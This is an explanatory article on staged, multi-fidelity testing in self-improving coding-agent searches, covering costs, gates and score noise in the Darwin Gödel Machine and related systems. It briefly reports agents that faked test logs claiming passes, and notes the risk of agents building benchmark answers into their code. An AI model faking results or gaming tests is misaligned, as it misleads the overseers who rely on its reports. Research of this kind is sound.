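# Staged and multi-fidelity evaluation in self-improving agent search

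## How a self-improving agent search uses test scores

A self-improving agent search is an automated procedure for making an AI agent better at some kind of work, most often programming. Software writes altered versions of the agent, tests each one on problems that a computer can score, and uses the scores to choose which versions to alter next. At the end, it returns a version that did well. Testing a version takes far more resources than writing one, so researchers have looked for ways to give most versions a short test and keep the long tests for the few that look promising. They call this staged evaluation, or multi-fidelity evaluation, because it combines short, rough tests with long, accurate ones.

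A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it run commands, open and change files, and see the results before it chooses its next step. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this software the scaffold, which others call a harness. It consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools, and the control logic that determines what the model sees and when it acts. An agent can improve through further training of the model or through changes to the scaffold, and Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. The searches described above change only the scaffold, so any real difference between two versions comes from code, prompts and tools. The news site The Decoder reported that the research institute Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changes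 a model's score on a widely used programming test.

### One round of the search

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search in detail. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a programming agent. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help one model and hinder another. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose results are marked automatically.

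The search begins with one deliberately simple agent that has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for showing a file or overwriting it whole. Each round produces a candidate, an altered version of the agent that the search scores. Candidates that still work go into an archive, from which the search picks parents for new candidates. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, with two or four candidates in progress at a time depending on the benchmark.

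A round starts with the choice of a parent. Each candidate in the archive gets a weight, and the search draws parents at random in proportion to the weights:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the candidate's score as a fraction of tasks solved, and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. The left-hand factor rises steeply with the score, and the right-hand factor shrinks as the number of working children grows. A candidate that has solved 40% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.269 ÷ 5, or about 0.054. A candidate at 30% with no children has a weight of 0.119, so the search selects it more than twice as often despite its lower score. Only a candidate with a perfect score is excluded, since it has no failures to learn from. All the others keep some chance of selection, so the search can return many rounds later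 to a version that scored badly but contained a useful idea.

The next step is diagnosis. In the general description of the method, the parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes a change. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this instead. It received the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, the faulty solution, and the tests that had rejected it. Its instructions were to find one improvement to general coding ability, not specific to any project, and to write it up as a request that a programmer could act on. Showing o1 the marking tests makes cheating possible, because a change could build the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes by hand and reported no sign of this.

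The parent then carries out the request as an ordinary programming job on its own code. One such change let the viewing tool show a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file. Another made the agent check its finished work and start over if it had changed nothing or only test files, with at most three attempts in total. Zhang and colleagues state that the design assumes an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at reprogramming itself. If so, a high-scoring agent makes a good parent both because its code is a better starting point and because it is better at editing that code.

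The search then tests the child. A task run is one attempt by one candidate at one benchmark task, and it ends in a pass or a fail. The score is the share of runs that passed. Because full tests are expensive, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests in steps of 10, 60 and 200 tasks on its main benchmark, and only strong candidates reach the last step. Each run also leaves a log, which the search uses in the next round of diagnosis.

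Finally, the search adds the child and its score to the archive if the child's code runs and the child can still edit a codebase. Otherwise, it discards the child. A child that meets these conditions is stored even if it scores below its parent. The agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and storing children, because in the released *Darwin Gödel Machine* code the outer loop and the coding agent are separate programs, and the agent edits only its own.

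### The two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks that recur throughout this line of work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it was built. Each problem starts from a report on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's developers later resolved. The agent gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a change to the code. Hidden tests then check the change. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. The rest pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems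 from an older collection and remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

OpenAI has since judged SWE-bench Verified unfit for measuring frontier models, because many of its remaining tests reject correct solutions and some of its problems appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark labels it "Flawed". These faults probably do less harm in a search that compares scaffolds around one fixed model, since every candidate benefits from the same memorised answers. A task whose tests reject correct work still wastes money in a search, because it tends to fail good and bad candidates alike.

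The other benchmark, Aider Polyglot, comes from the makers of the open-source programming assistant aider (2024). It contains 225 exercises from Exercism, a practice site for people learning to program: 49 in JavaScript, 47 in Java, 39 in Go, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust and 26 in C++. Most tasks ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file, while a SWE-bench task may need edits to several files in a large project. On the official leaderboard, a model that fails gets a second attempt after seeing the test results, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the agent the results during the task, so their scores and the leaderboard's measure different things.

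The way aider picked its exercises matters for any attempt to test agents with less compute. Its earlier benchmark used 133 Python exercises, and the best models were solving more than 80% of them, so each new record came from solving only one or two more. For the replacement, aider had seven models attempt all 697 exercises that Exercism offers in the six languages. All seven solved 258 of them, and none solved 66. Aider kept the 225 that three or fewer models had solved, reasoning that easy problems raise every score without showing which model is better.

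### Three decisions that rest on a score

A search uses test scores to decide whether a new candidate still works, which candidates become parents, and which one it returns at the end. A wrong decision has different consequences in each case.

A handful of tasks will usually show whether a candidate works. For example, an agent that has broken its own editing tool fails nearly everything. Rejecting a sound candidate is a more serious mistake than admitting a useless one, because the search discards the rejected candidate and can never build on it. Admitting a useless candidate does little harm because, under the weighting rule above, a childless candidate that solved nothing would have a weight of about 0.007, one-fortieth the weight of a childless candidate that scored 40%.

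The search chooses parents by their search-time score, an estimate that often comes from few tasks. It chooses again in every round, which reduces the effect of errors in the score. If a candidate that really solves 40% of tasks scores 50% by luck, its weight rises from 0.269 to 0.5, and the search draws it nearly twice as often as it should. As the candidate accumulates working children, its weight falls and the search draws other parents more often. The search therefore spends a few rounds on a weaker parent, whose children may still turn out well.

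Final selection, the choice of the one candidate that the search returns, happens once, so no later round can correct a wrong pick. The published algorithm for the Darwin Gödel Machine instead returns the whole archive, and Zhang and colleagues then report on the best agent in it. Readers also tend to take the selected agent's score as a measure of its ability. The search can choose correctly if the scores rank the candidates in the right order, but the reported score must also be accurate. If a test raised every candidate's score by the same five points, the search would still choose correctly, but the published score would be five points too high.

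All of this assumes that the score comes from outside the agent. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which took part in the work, describes agents that claimed to have run tests, wrote a fake log showing that the tests passed, and later treated the log as real. An agent's own report of success would therefore be a poor guide to any of the three decisions. The benchmark's hidden tests run on the code the agent produces, regardless of what its log contains.

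### Why a rerun gives a different score

The same candidate can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with no change to its code. A language model chooses each piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, and the temperature setting controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 in every experiment, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. A small early difference can lead the agent to open a different file, settle on a different explanation of the fault, and write a different fix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their measurements noisy. OpenAI found similar inconsistency when it ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the problems.

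The test setup also adds some variation. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because they do not run reliably on its systems, for instance when a test needs network access.

It helps to give each task a probability. Let $p_j$ be the chance that a certain candidate solves task $j$ in one run. The candidate's true score on a benchmark of $N$ tasks is then the average of these chances:

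$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

A test yields only passes and fails, not $\theta$ itself. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and a candidate's chances of passing them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so its true score is 50%. If it runs each task once, the probability is 0.455 each for one pass and two passes, and 0.045 each for none and three. The candidate cannot score 50% on any single test, and its scores on two tests will differ about 58% of the time. Using more tasks, or running each task more times, reduces this disagreement but costs more.

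Fidelity is how closely a test reproduces the full benchmark score. Chance and a poor choice of tasks both lower it, but repeating the test corrects only for chance. For example, if a candidate's only change helps it handle the Rust compiler's error messages, a short version of Aider Polyglot made up of the 34 Python exercises would show no gain, however many times the search ran it.

Tests that take less compute usually have lower fidelity, but a search may not need the full score if the test still ranks the candidates in the same order. In the aider trial, all seven models solved 258 of the 697 exercises, and none solved another 66. Removing those 324 exercises, 46% of the pool, would have changed each model's percentage but not the ranking, because they add the same number of passes to every model's total. However, aider could identify them only after all seven models had attempted every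 exercise.

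## Why testing variants costs more than writing them

Writing a candidate is one programming job. Testing it takes one programming job per task, and a benchmark has dozens or hundreds of tasks. Suppose a search writes $M$ candidates, pays $e$ for each self-edit (the diagnosis and the change to the code), and gives each candidate $N$ task runs at a price of $c$ per run. Its bill is

$$C = Me + MNc$$

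and the share of the bill that goes to testing is

$$\frac{Nc}{e+Nc}=\frac{N}{N+e/c}$$

The number of candidates cancels out, so a longer search costs more but splits its spending between writing and testing in the same proportion. That split depends on the number of tasks per candidate, $N$, and on $e/c$, the cost of a self-edit divided by the cost of a task run. If candidates get different numbers of tasks, $N$ is the average.

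### The price of one step

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) gives separate costs for the steps of SIFT, a search method in which a language model compares candidates' code to decide which to test first. A self-edit by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini cost about $0.12. A test on 50 Aider Polyglot tasks, with o3-mini running the agent, cost $6.00, about 50 times as much.

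Evaluating an agent on 50 tasks costs $6, or $0.12 per task, which is the same as the cost of one self-edit. The evaluation therefore costs 50 times as much as the edit because it runs 50 tasks. One would expect this if editing an agent is a programming job about as large as a benchmark task and the two models have similar prices.

The ratio is smaller for computing time. Fu and colleagues recorded 0.186 CPU hours (hours of use of one processor core) for a self-edit and 2.6 for the 50-task test, or 14 times as much. A self-edit took about 11 minutes of CPU time, and an average task run took three. With enough machines, a search can run all 50 tasks at once and finish them in the time the slowest one takes, so testing may add less to the search's running time than to its cost. But model providers limit how many requests a customer can send. Zhang and colleagues chose o3-mini for their Polyglot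 tests partly to avoid the limits they faced with Anthropic's Claude.

Task runs are expensive because agents work in steps. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *EarlyEval* that every step needs at least one call to the model, and a single task can take dozens of steps. A conventional exam question needs far less. Each new call usually resends the run's history so far. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the repeated text still makes up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Progress*.

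### The Darwin Gödel Machine's bill

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. The run went through 80 candidates, two at a time, so each took a little over eight hours on average. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) at $350, or $5.83 per task. They do not divide the $22,000 between testing and self-editing, but their other figures allow an estimate.

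The paper reports that 41 of the 80 candidates (51.3%) could still edit code. If each of those 41 ran 60 tasks, their tests would have cost $14,350. If the other 39 stopped after 10 tasks, they would have added $2,275, for a total of $16,625, or 76% of the $22,000 bill. The remaining $5,375 had to cover 80 self-edits and the longer tests of the strongest candidates, each of which ran a further 140 tasks for about $817. Six of these longer tests would leave $475 for the self-edits, or about $6 each, close to the price of one task run. Testing would then account for 98% of the bill.

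The same arithmetic can be applied to two other runs, in which Zhang and colleagues switched off either the archive or the agents' ability to improve their own editing. In each run, 26 of the 80 candidates (32.5%) worked, which gives an estimate of $12,250 for the first two steps of testing. But Zhang and colleagues report only about $10,000 for each whole run. The method overstates what weak agents cost, probably because they use less of the model's time, and the paper does note that better agents tend to be more expensive to run. Reducing the Darwin Gödel Machine's $16,625 estimate in the same proportion gives about 62% of its $22,000 bill, before any of the longer tests. Testing therefore probably took between three-fifths and nearly all of the bill.

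Testing also seems to explain the difference in cost between the runs. If all three runs wrote 80 candidates, the number of self-edits cannot explain why the full system cost $12,000 more. More of its candidates worked, so more went on to longer tests, and its better agents used more computation on each task. Some of the extra money may also have gone into self-edits, since the better agents did the editing too.

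The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* attributes most of the cost to the loop structure, the staged evaluations and the parallel generation of agents. It is wrong about parallel generation, which shortens the search without raising its cost.

### What other searches spent

Papers on later searches report far smaller figures, but with different models, benchmarks and run lengths. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared their search, which decides after each task run what to test or edit next, with their own rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They gave each method 800 task runs, enough to test only 13 candidates on 60 tasks each.

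| Search | Benchmark | Model running the tasks | Size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original run | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 80 candidates | about $22,000; two weeks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, later rerun | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | GPT-5 mini | 800 task runs | 1,231 CPU hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | GPT-5 mini | 800 task runs | 517 CPU hours |
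| Darwin Gödel Machine, later rerun | Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 800 task runs | 2,385 CPU hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 800 task runs | 347 CPU hours |
| SIFT | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 candidates | $34.30; 224 CPU hours; 6.7 hours |
| SIFT | Polyglot, 50 tasks | o3-mini | 20 candidates | $86.80; 59 CPU hours; 2.1 hours |

The original $22,000 is about 250 times the $86.80 that SIFT spent with o3-mini. Differences in model, benchmark and run length can explain almost all of that gap without a better search method. A SWE-bench task run on Claude cost 49 to 70 times as much as a Polyglot task run on o3-mini, depending on whether the o3-mini price comes from Fu and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. The SIFT run was also a quarter as long. Multiplying these two differences gives a gap of 195 to 280 times.

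CPU hours are no better for comparing searches. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine made the same number of task runs with the same models, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used almost seven times as many CPU hours. Wang and colleagues count the hours allocated to a search, and they expected the Huxley-Gödel Machine, their own method, to need fewer because it starts a new job on a processor as soon as the last one ends. The difference therefore probably includes a good deal of idle time. Of the two SIFT runs, the one with o3-mini cost two and a half times as much but used a quarter as many CPU hours.

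For SIFT with o3-mini, Fu and colleagues report 20 candidates, $86.80 and 59 CPU hours in one place, and 30 candidates, $150 and 42 CPU hours in another. The costs per candidate are similar, at $4.34 and $5.00, but the longer run should not have used fewer CPU hours. In the itemised $86.80 total, the model that compared candidates cost $15.70, and 20 self-edits at $0.12 would have cost $2.40. That leaves $68.70, or 79%, for task runs, even though the search was designed to avoid testing.

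### When testing does not dominate

Fu and colleagues observe that earlier researchers usually used a cheaper model for the task runs because testing dominates the cost. Making task runs cheaper raises $e/c$, which weakens the claim that testing dominates. The table shows testing's share of the total cost for three values of $e/c$.

| Price of a self-edit | 10 tasks | 60 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
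| 1 task run | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10 task runs | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 70 task runs | 12.5% | 46% | 74% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's own Polyglot experiment could have come close to the bottom row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the changes and o3-mini ran the tests, at $5 for 60 tasks, or about $0.083 each. Zhang and colleagues do not report the cost of a self-edit. If it was about the same as for a SWE-bench task run by the same model, which also involves changing an existing codebase, writing a candidate cost $5.83, more than testing it on 60 tasks. The true figure may well be lower, because an agent's own code is much smaller than the large projects in SWE-bench. Even at a third of that cost, self-edits would have taken 28% of the total spent on self-edits and testing.

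Fu and colleagues reproduced this setup but used gpt-5-mini to write the self-edits, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been retired. Their ratio of 50 to 1 therefore comes from a search with a cheap editor, and it is weak evidence about searches with an expensive one, which are now common. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 for editing and GPT-5 mini for testing on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, they used a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model for editing and a 30-billion-parameter one for testing.

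The claim can also fail on tasks other than programming. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that rewrites itself while answering questions on reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and science. Thirty self-improvements cost about $15, mostly because the agent's memory of everything it had tried grew with every change, whereas answering a question took few steps. The agent's developers propose a better method of forgetting, which would have been the cheapest way to reduce that cost. They put the cost of Meta Agent Search, an earlier method in which a fixed agent designs new ones, at $300, and attribute Gödel Agent's lower cost to faster convergence.

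In their mathematical analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that each self-edit uses one unit of the budget and that nothing else, including testing, takes time. Their experiments instead limit the number of task runs. The assumption simplifies the proofs, but a method that is optimal under it could be a poor choice when testing each edit takes 50 or more task runs.

### What replication adds

Each cost above is for one search. Chance affects whole searches as well as single task runs, so one search is not enough to tell whether a method works reliably. Researchers also run ablations, which repeat the search with one component removed. Running a method and two ablations three times each takes nine searches. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices of $22,000 per full search and $10,000 per ablation, the total is $126,000.

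Zhang and colleagues did their three repeats on Polyglot, where the agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The choice is understandable given the price. Even if all 80 candidates in each repeat had run 60 Polyglot tasks, the tests would have cost a total of $1,200, less than testing four candidates on 60 SWE-bench tasks. So the evidence for reliability comes from the cheaper benchmark, and the headline gain on SWE-bench is based on much less repetition. Fu and colleagues also repeated their o3-mini search three more times on Polyglot, with final scores between 32.0% and 35.6%, but they ran one search per condition when they compared judge models on a harder benchmark of command-line tasks.

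*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared three search methods, each with two models and two benchmarks. Each search used 9,280 task runs on Polyglot or 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. The two methods that score an edit before testing it used 6,144 of these runs to build the scoring formula, testing 96 trial edits four times each on 16 tasks. Because the study repeated every combination of method, model and benchmark 12 times, its searches used about 1.28 million task runs in total.

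They could afford this because their agent is simple. It writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more if they fail, so each task run needs only a few model calls. At $5.83 per run, the same number of runs would have cost about $7.5 million.

Even twelve runs left some comparisons inconclusive. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, their method beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents by 1.92 percentage points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.87 to 4.70. If the average difference and the spread stayed the same, excluding zero would take roughly twice as many runs. Halving either the price of a task run or the number of tasks would pay for the extra runs, although using fewer tasks might lead each search to make worse choices.

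### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of running a task has changed so quickly that any dollar figure soon goes out of date. Gundlach and colleagues combined records of model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model used on a benchmark. Token prices alone don't show the full cost, because newer models often write much more before they answer.

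The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 on competition mathematics. These figures cover the models with the best available trade-off between price and score. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and had a 90% confidence interval of 0.68 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the data do not rule out an increase.

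By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because each further gain took a larger model or longer reasoning. The estimate is based on five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost of a full test stayed about the same, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test once.

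More recent prices suggest that programming tests have become cheaper for strong models as well. Shi and colleagues collected the costs of one pass over all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in June 2026, using the OpenHands agent. The costs ranged from $715 for the model listed as Claude 5 to $935 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at $760. That is $1.43 to $1.87 per task, about a quarter to a third of the $5.83 that Zhang and colleagues paid for a much weaker model. The comparison is loose, because the agents differ and the 60 tasks in the earlier figure came from just two software projects. At the newer prices, the 2,460 task runs estimated above at $14,350 would have cost between $3,500 and $4,600 about a year later.

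However, the price difference between models varies by benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified but the cheapest on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose 517 tasks cost $641 with Gemini and $2,270 with Claude 5. A research team choosing a model to run its tests would have to measure the price on its own tasks.

Falling prices make a search cheaper without necessarily changing the share of its cost that goes to testing. If the same model does the editing and the task runs, a price cut reduces $e$ and $c$ in proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The share changes when the two prices change at different rates. For example, a search might use a model of fixed ability for the task runs, with its price falling to a fifth each year, and the newest leading model for the editing, with its price tripling each year. Both rates are at the slower end of the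 ranges that Gundlach and colleagues report. If a 50-task test initially costs 50 times as much as a self-edit, the ratio Fu and colleagues measured, it would cost only 3.3 times as much after one year. After two years, the self-edit would cost 4.5 times as much as the test.

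## Staged tests: the Darwin Gödel Machine's steps of 10, 60 and 200 tasks

Staged testing reduces the number of task runs, while a cheaper model reduces the price of each run. A candidate must pass a test, called a gate, before the search runs a more expensive one, so the search stops testing candidates that do badly early on.

A validity gate checks whether the candidate works at all, which for a coding agent means that its code runs and it can still edit files. A performance gate checks whether a working candidate is good enough to test further. A few tasks are enough for a validity gate, but a performance gate is harder to run on so few. Ten runs are hardly enough to distinguish an agent that solves 35% of tasks from one that solves 45%, and whether 45% is good depends on what else the search has found.

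Neither gate has to decide whether the search keeps the candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards a candidate that fails its validity gate. A candidate that fails the performance gate gets no more tests, but it stays in the archive and can still become a parent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, use "gate" to mean the decision to admit a candidate to the archive, and call the optional check before it "validate".

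### The procedure on SWE-bench

| Step | New tasks | Projects the tasks come from | Who takes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 10 | Django (10) | every candidate |
| 60 tasks | 50 | Django (25), Sphinx (25) | candidates that can still edit code |
| 200 tasks | 140 | Django (118), Astropy (22) | candidates that solved more than 40% of the 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two |

The 60-task score includes the results from the first ten tasks, and the 200-task score includes those from the first 60. Zhang and colleagues based the 50 tasks added in the second step on SWE-bench-verified-mini, a small version of SWE-bench Verified that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn designed to be representative of the full benchmark.

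The ten-task step is the validity gate. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a check of basic editing ability and give no pass mark. In their pseudocode, the search tests a child agent on the benchmark before checking whether it works, so even a broken agent uses up task runs.

To get the full test, a candidate must pass a 40% score threshold and rank in the top two of the archive. The threshold keeps the first few working candidates from all getting the full test, since almost anything ranks in the top two of a nearly empty archive. The ranking rule matters later in the search, because once scores reach 45%, the threshold alone would let through every child that matched its parent's score.

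Zhang and colleagues call the 40% threshold a heuristic, which they chose after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs, and they give no formula for it. On 60 tasks, "over 40%" means at least 25 solved. Their starting agent solved 20.0% and the best agent of the run 50.0%, so the threshold screened out agents for much of that search. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, into the best agent without changing its code, it solved 59.5% of the 200 tasks. In a search that began near that level, almost every working child would pass the 40% threshold, and only the ranking rule would limit the number of full tests.

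### How many task runs the gates save

Let $M$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the share that pass the validity gate, and $k$ the number that take the full test. The search then makes

$$R = 10M + 50qM + 140k$$

task runs. With 80 candidates, 41 of which could still edit code, the ten-task step takes 800 runs and the next step 2,050. That makes 2,850, and each full test adds 140. Running all 80 candidates on all 200 tasks would take 16,000 runs, or about $93,000 at $5.83 per run.

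The value of $k$ has to be an assumption. Zhang and colleagues mark how many tasks each agent ran by the colour of its border in a diagram of the archive. Six is a reasonable guess, since that is about as many full tests as the $22,000 bill leaves room for. A rough calculation from the ranking rule gives a similar number. If candidates arrive in random order of quality, the $j$-th agent to enter the archive has a chance of $2/j$ of ranking in the top two on arrival. Counting the starting agent as the first entry, the expected number among the next 41 is

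$$\sum_{j=2}^{42}\frac{2}{j}\approx 6.7$$

In a real search, agents tend to improve over time, so more new ones reach the top two, but the 40% rule removes some of the early ones.

With six full tests, the total is 3,690 runs, 23% of the 16,000. The search would still have made far fewer than 16,000 runs with more full tests. Twelve would bring the total to 4,530, and testing all 41 working candidates on 200 tasks would bring it to 8,590, just over half of the 16,000. Without gates, 3,690 runs would have been enough to test 18 candidates on 200 tasks each.

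About 60% of the runs saved come from the validity gate, which checks whether an agent works, the easier of the two judgements. It saved 190 runs on each of 39 broken candidates, or 7,410 in total. The performance gate saved 140 runs on each of 35 working candidates, or 4,900. The validity gate's share of the dollars saved is probably lower, since weak agents tend to cost less per run.

At least one agent probably took the 200-task test without passing the 40% performance gate. The version of the search without an archive ended with an agent that scored 23.0%, which is 46 out of 200. No whole number of passes out of 60 gives that figure (13 is 21.7% and 14 is 23.3%). Zhang and colleagues may have run the full test on this agent to get a comparable final score for every version of the search.

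### The procedure on Polyglot

The Polyglot evaluation has only two steps. Every candidate runs ten tasks, and those that solve more than 40% of them, meaning at least five, go on to a larger set of 50. Zhang and colleagues' appendix lists these as an "additional 50", though their description of an expanded 50-task subset leaves unclear whether the first ten are included. Only one task, the Python version of an exercise about dominoes, appears in both lists, so a candidate that reaches the second step makes 60 runs on 59 different tasks.

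The reported scores show that only tasks on the longer list count toward the score. The starting agent scored 14.0% and the best agent 38.0%, which are 7 and 19 out of 50. Neither score is possible out of 60, where the nearest would be 13.3% or 15.0% for the starting agent and 38.3% for the best one.

On SWE-bench, the ten-task results count toward the 60-task score, so the gate adds no runs even if every candidate passes. On Polyglot, the ten runs only determine whether a candidate goes on to the 50 tasks. If $x$ of the 80 candidates pass, the search makes $800 + 50x$ runs, compared with 4,000 if all 80 went straight to the 50 tasks. The gate therefore saves runs only if fewer than 64 candidates pass.

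The Polyglot threshold of 40% on ten tasks tests performance, whereas the SWE-bench gate at the same stage tests validity. The threshold is demanding, since the best agent of the whole run solved only 38.0% of the 50 tasks. Either the first ten tasks are easier than the 50, or that agent did better on them than it usually would. With so few tasks, the gate also rejects some good candidates by chance.

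### Scores of different lengths in one archive

The archive stores one score per candidate, and the rule for choosing parents treats all scores alike. Zhang and colleagues describe a SWE-bench archive with some scores from 60 tasks and others from 200, and a Polyglot archive with some from 10 and others from 50. If the stored score is the share of tasks solved at the last step a candidate reached, some candidates get a higher score by failing to qualify for the next step than they would by advancing.

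Two Polyglot candidates of about equal ability can get different parent weights because of the gate. Suppose one solves four of the first ten tasks, fails the gate and enters the archive at 40%, while the other solves five, passes, and enters at 28% after solving 14 of the 50. The parent rule gives the first a weight of 0.269 and the second a weight of 0.100, so the search chooses the candidate that failed 2.7 times as often, even though it has more evidence about the one that passed. A childless candidate that stopped at four out of ten would also outweigh the run's best agent, whose score of 38.0% gives a weight of at most 0.231.

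The same thing can happen on SWE-bench in a milder form. Suppose the top two agents in the archive score 50% and 46%. Candidate A solves 29 of the 60 tasks (48.3%), ranks second, takes the full test and scores 43%. Candidate B then solves 27 of 60 (45%) and ranks third, so it skips the full test and keeps its 45%. B now ranks above A in the archive, although A solved more of the 60 tasks that both ran.

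Scores move between steps partly by chance and partly because the task mix changes. Sphinx supplies 25 of the 60 tasks, or 42%, but only 12.5% of the 200, while Django's share rises from 58% to 76.5%. An agent that reliably solves 60% of Django tasks and 20% of the others would score 60% on the first ten tasks, 43.3% on 60 and 50.6% on 200. Its weight in parent selection would be about 50% higher after the full test than after the 60-task step, solely because the task mix changed.

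The 200-task score may still be a fair guide to the full benchmark. OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, a hand-designed agent that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks and 53.0% of all 500. That is only one agent, and the comparison does not cover the 60-task test, whose mix of tasks differs most from the full benchmark.

The ranking rule partly protects the choice of a final agent from the uneven scores, which mainly affect which agents become parents. A candidate misses the full test if it solved 40% or less, or if two others already ranked above it. Stored scores do not change afterwards, so a candidate that missed the test because of its rank can never lead the archive. Once any candidate has a stored score above 40%, the one with the highest score has always taken all 200 tasks.

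A simple fix for parent selection would be to compare SWE-bench candidates only on the 60 tasks that all of them have run, and to keep the other 140 results for deciding which agent is best. This would require no extra runs, but it would ignore some information about the strongest candidates, which is presumably why a designer would rather use all the results.

### AlphaEvolve's cascade

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a similar system of gates for a different kind of search. It uses language models to rewrite algorithms, such as a procedure for multiplying matrices, and scores each new program by running it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional "evaluation cascade". The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a new program reaches a set only if its results on all the earlier ones are promising enough. Before the cascade, each program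 runs at small scale so that faulty code drops out early. According to the paper, the system can use around 100 hours of compute to evaluate one program, so dropping faulty code early can save a lot of compute.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's later steps have more tasks, but nothing in its procedure makes those tasks harder. AlphaEvolve's steps increase in difficulty. Ordering by difficulty works if a program that fails the easy cases would also fail the hard ones, because one easy case can then rule out a program that would otherwise have run for hours on hard ones. But the cascade also removes any program that is unusually good at hard cases and bad at easy ones.

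A candidate that fails ten hard tasks may be broken or just weak. The 258 exercises that aider threw out as too easy would make a better validity gate, since a working agent should solve nearly all of them and a broken one would not.

Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, with instructions for building the software that runs the tests. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides it into three gates:

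- Validation looks for syntax errors and security problems without running the program's main logic.
- Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many correctness tests it passes.
- Evaluation measures the thing the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

A program that fails validation skips the rest of the evaluation and gets a flat penalty. The guide suggests a score of minus one trillion, while Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests −10,000 or −100,000. The exact size hardly matters as long as no real score comes near it. The penalty ranks a program that fails validation, the check that takes the least compute, below every program that got further. In the Polyglot archive, by contrast, a candidate that failed a gate can rank above one that passed.

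The same guidance recommends gentler scoring for verification. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8, so that its score shows it is close to correct. Even strict requirements should be expressed as penalties that shrink as the program gets nearer to meeting them. This makes sense for a search that learns from near misses, and the Darwin Gödel Machine follows the same idea when it stores weak candidates. Google Cloud still recommends a large negative score for programs that cheat to get a good result.

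The Darwin Gödel Machine ran ten tasks on each of its 39 broken candidates, which would cost about $2,300 at the price of a SWE-bench run. Validation without any task runs might have caught many of them for a few cents each, by checking that a candidate's code starts and then asking it to change one line in a small practice file.

### GEPA's check against the parent

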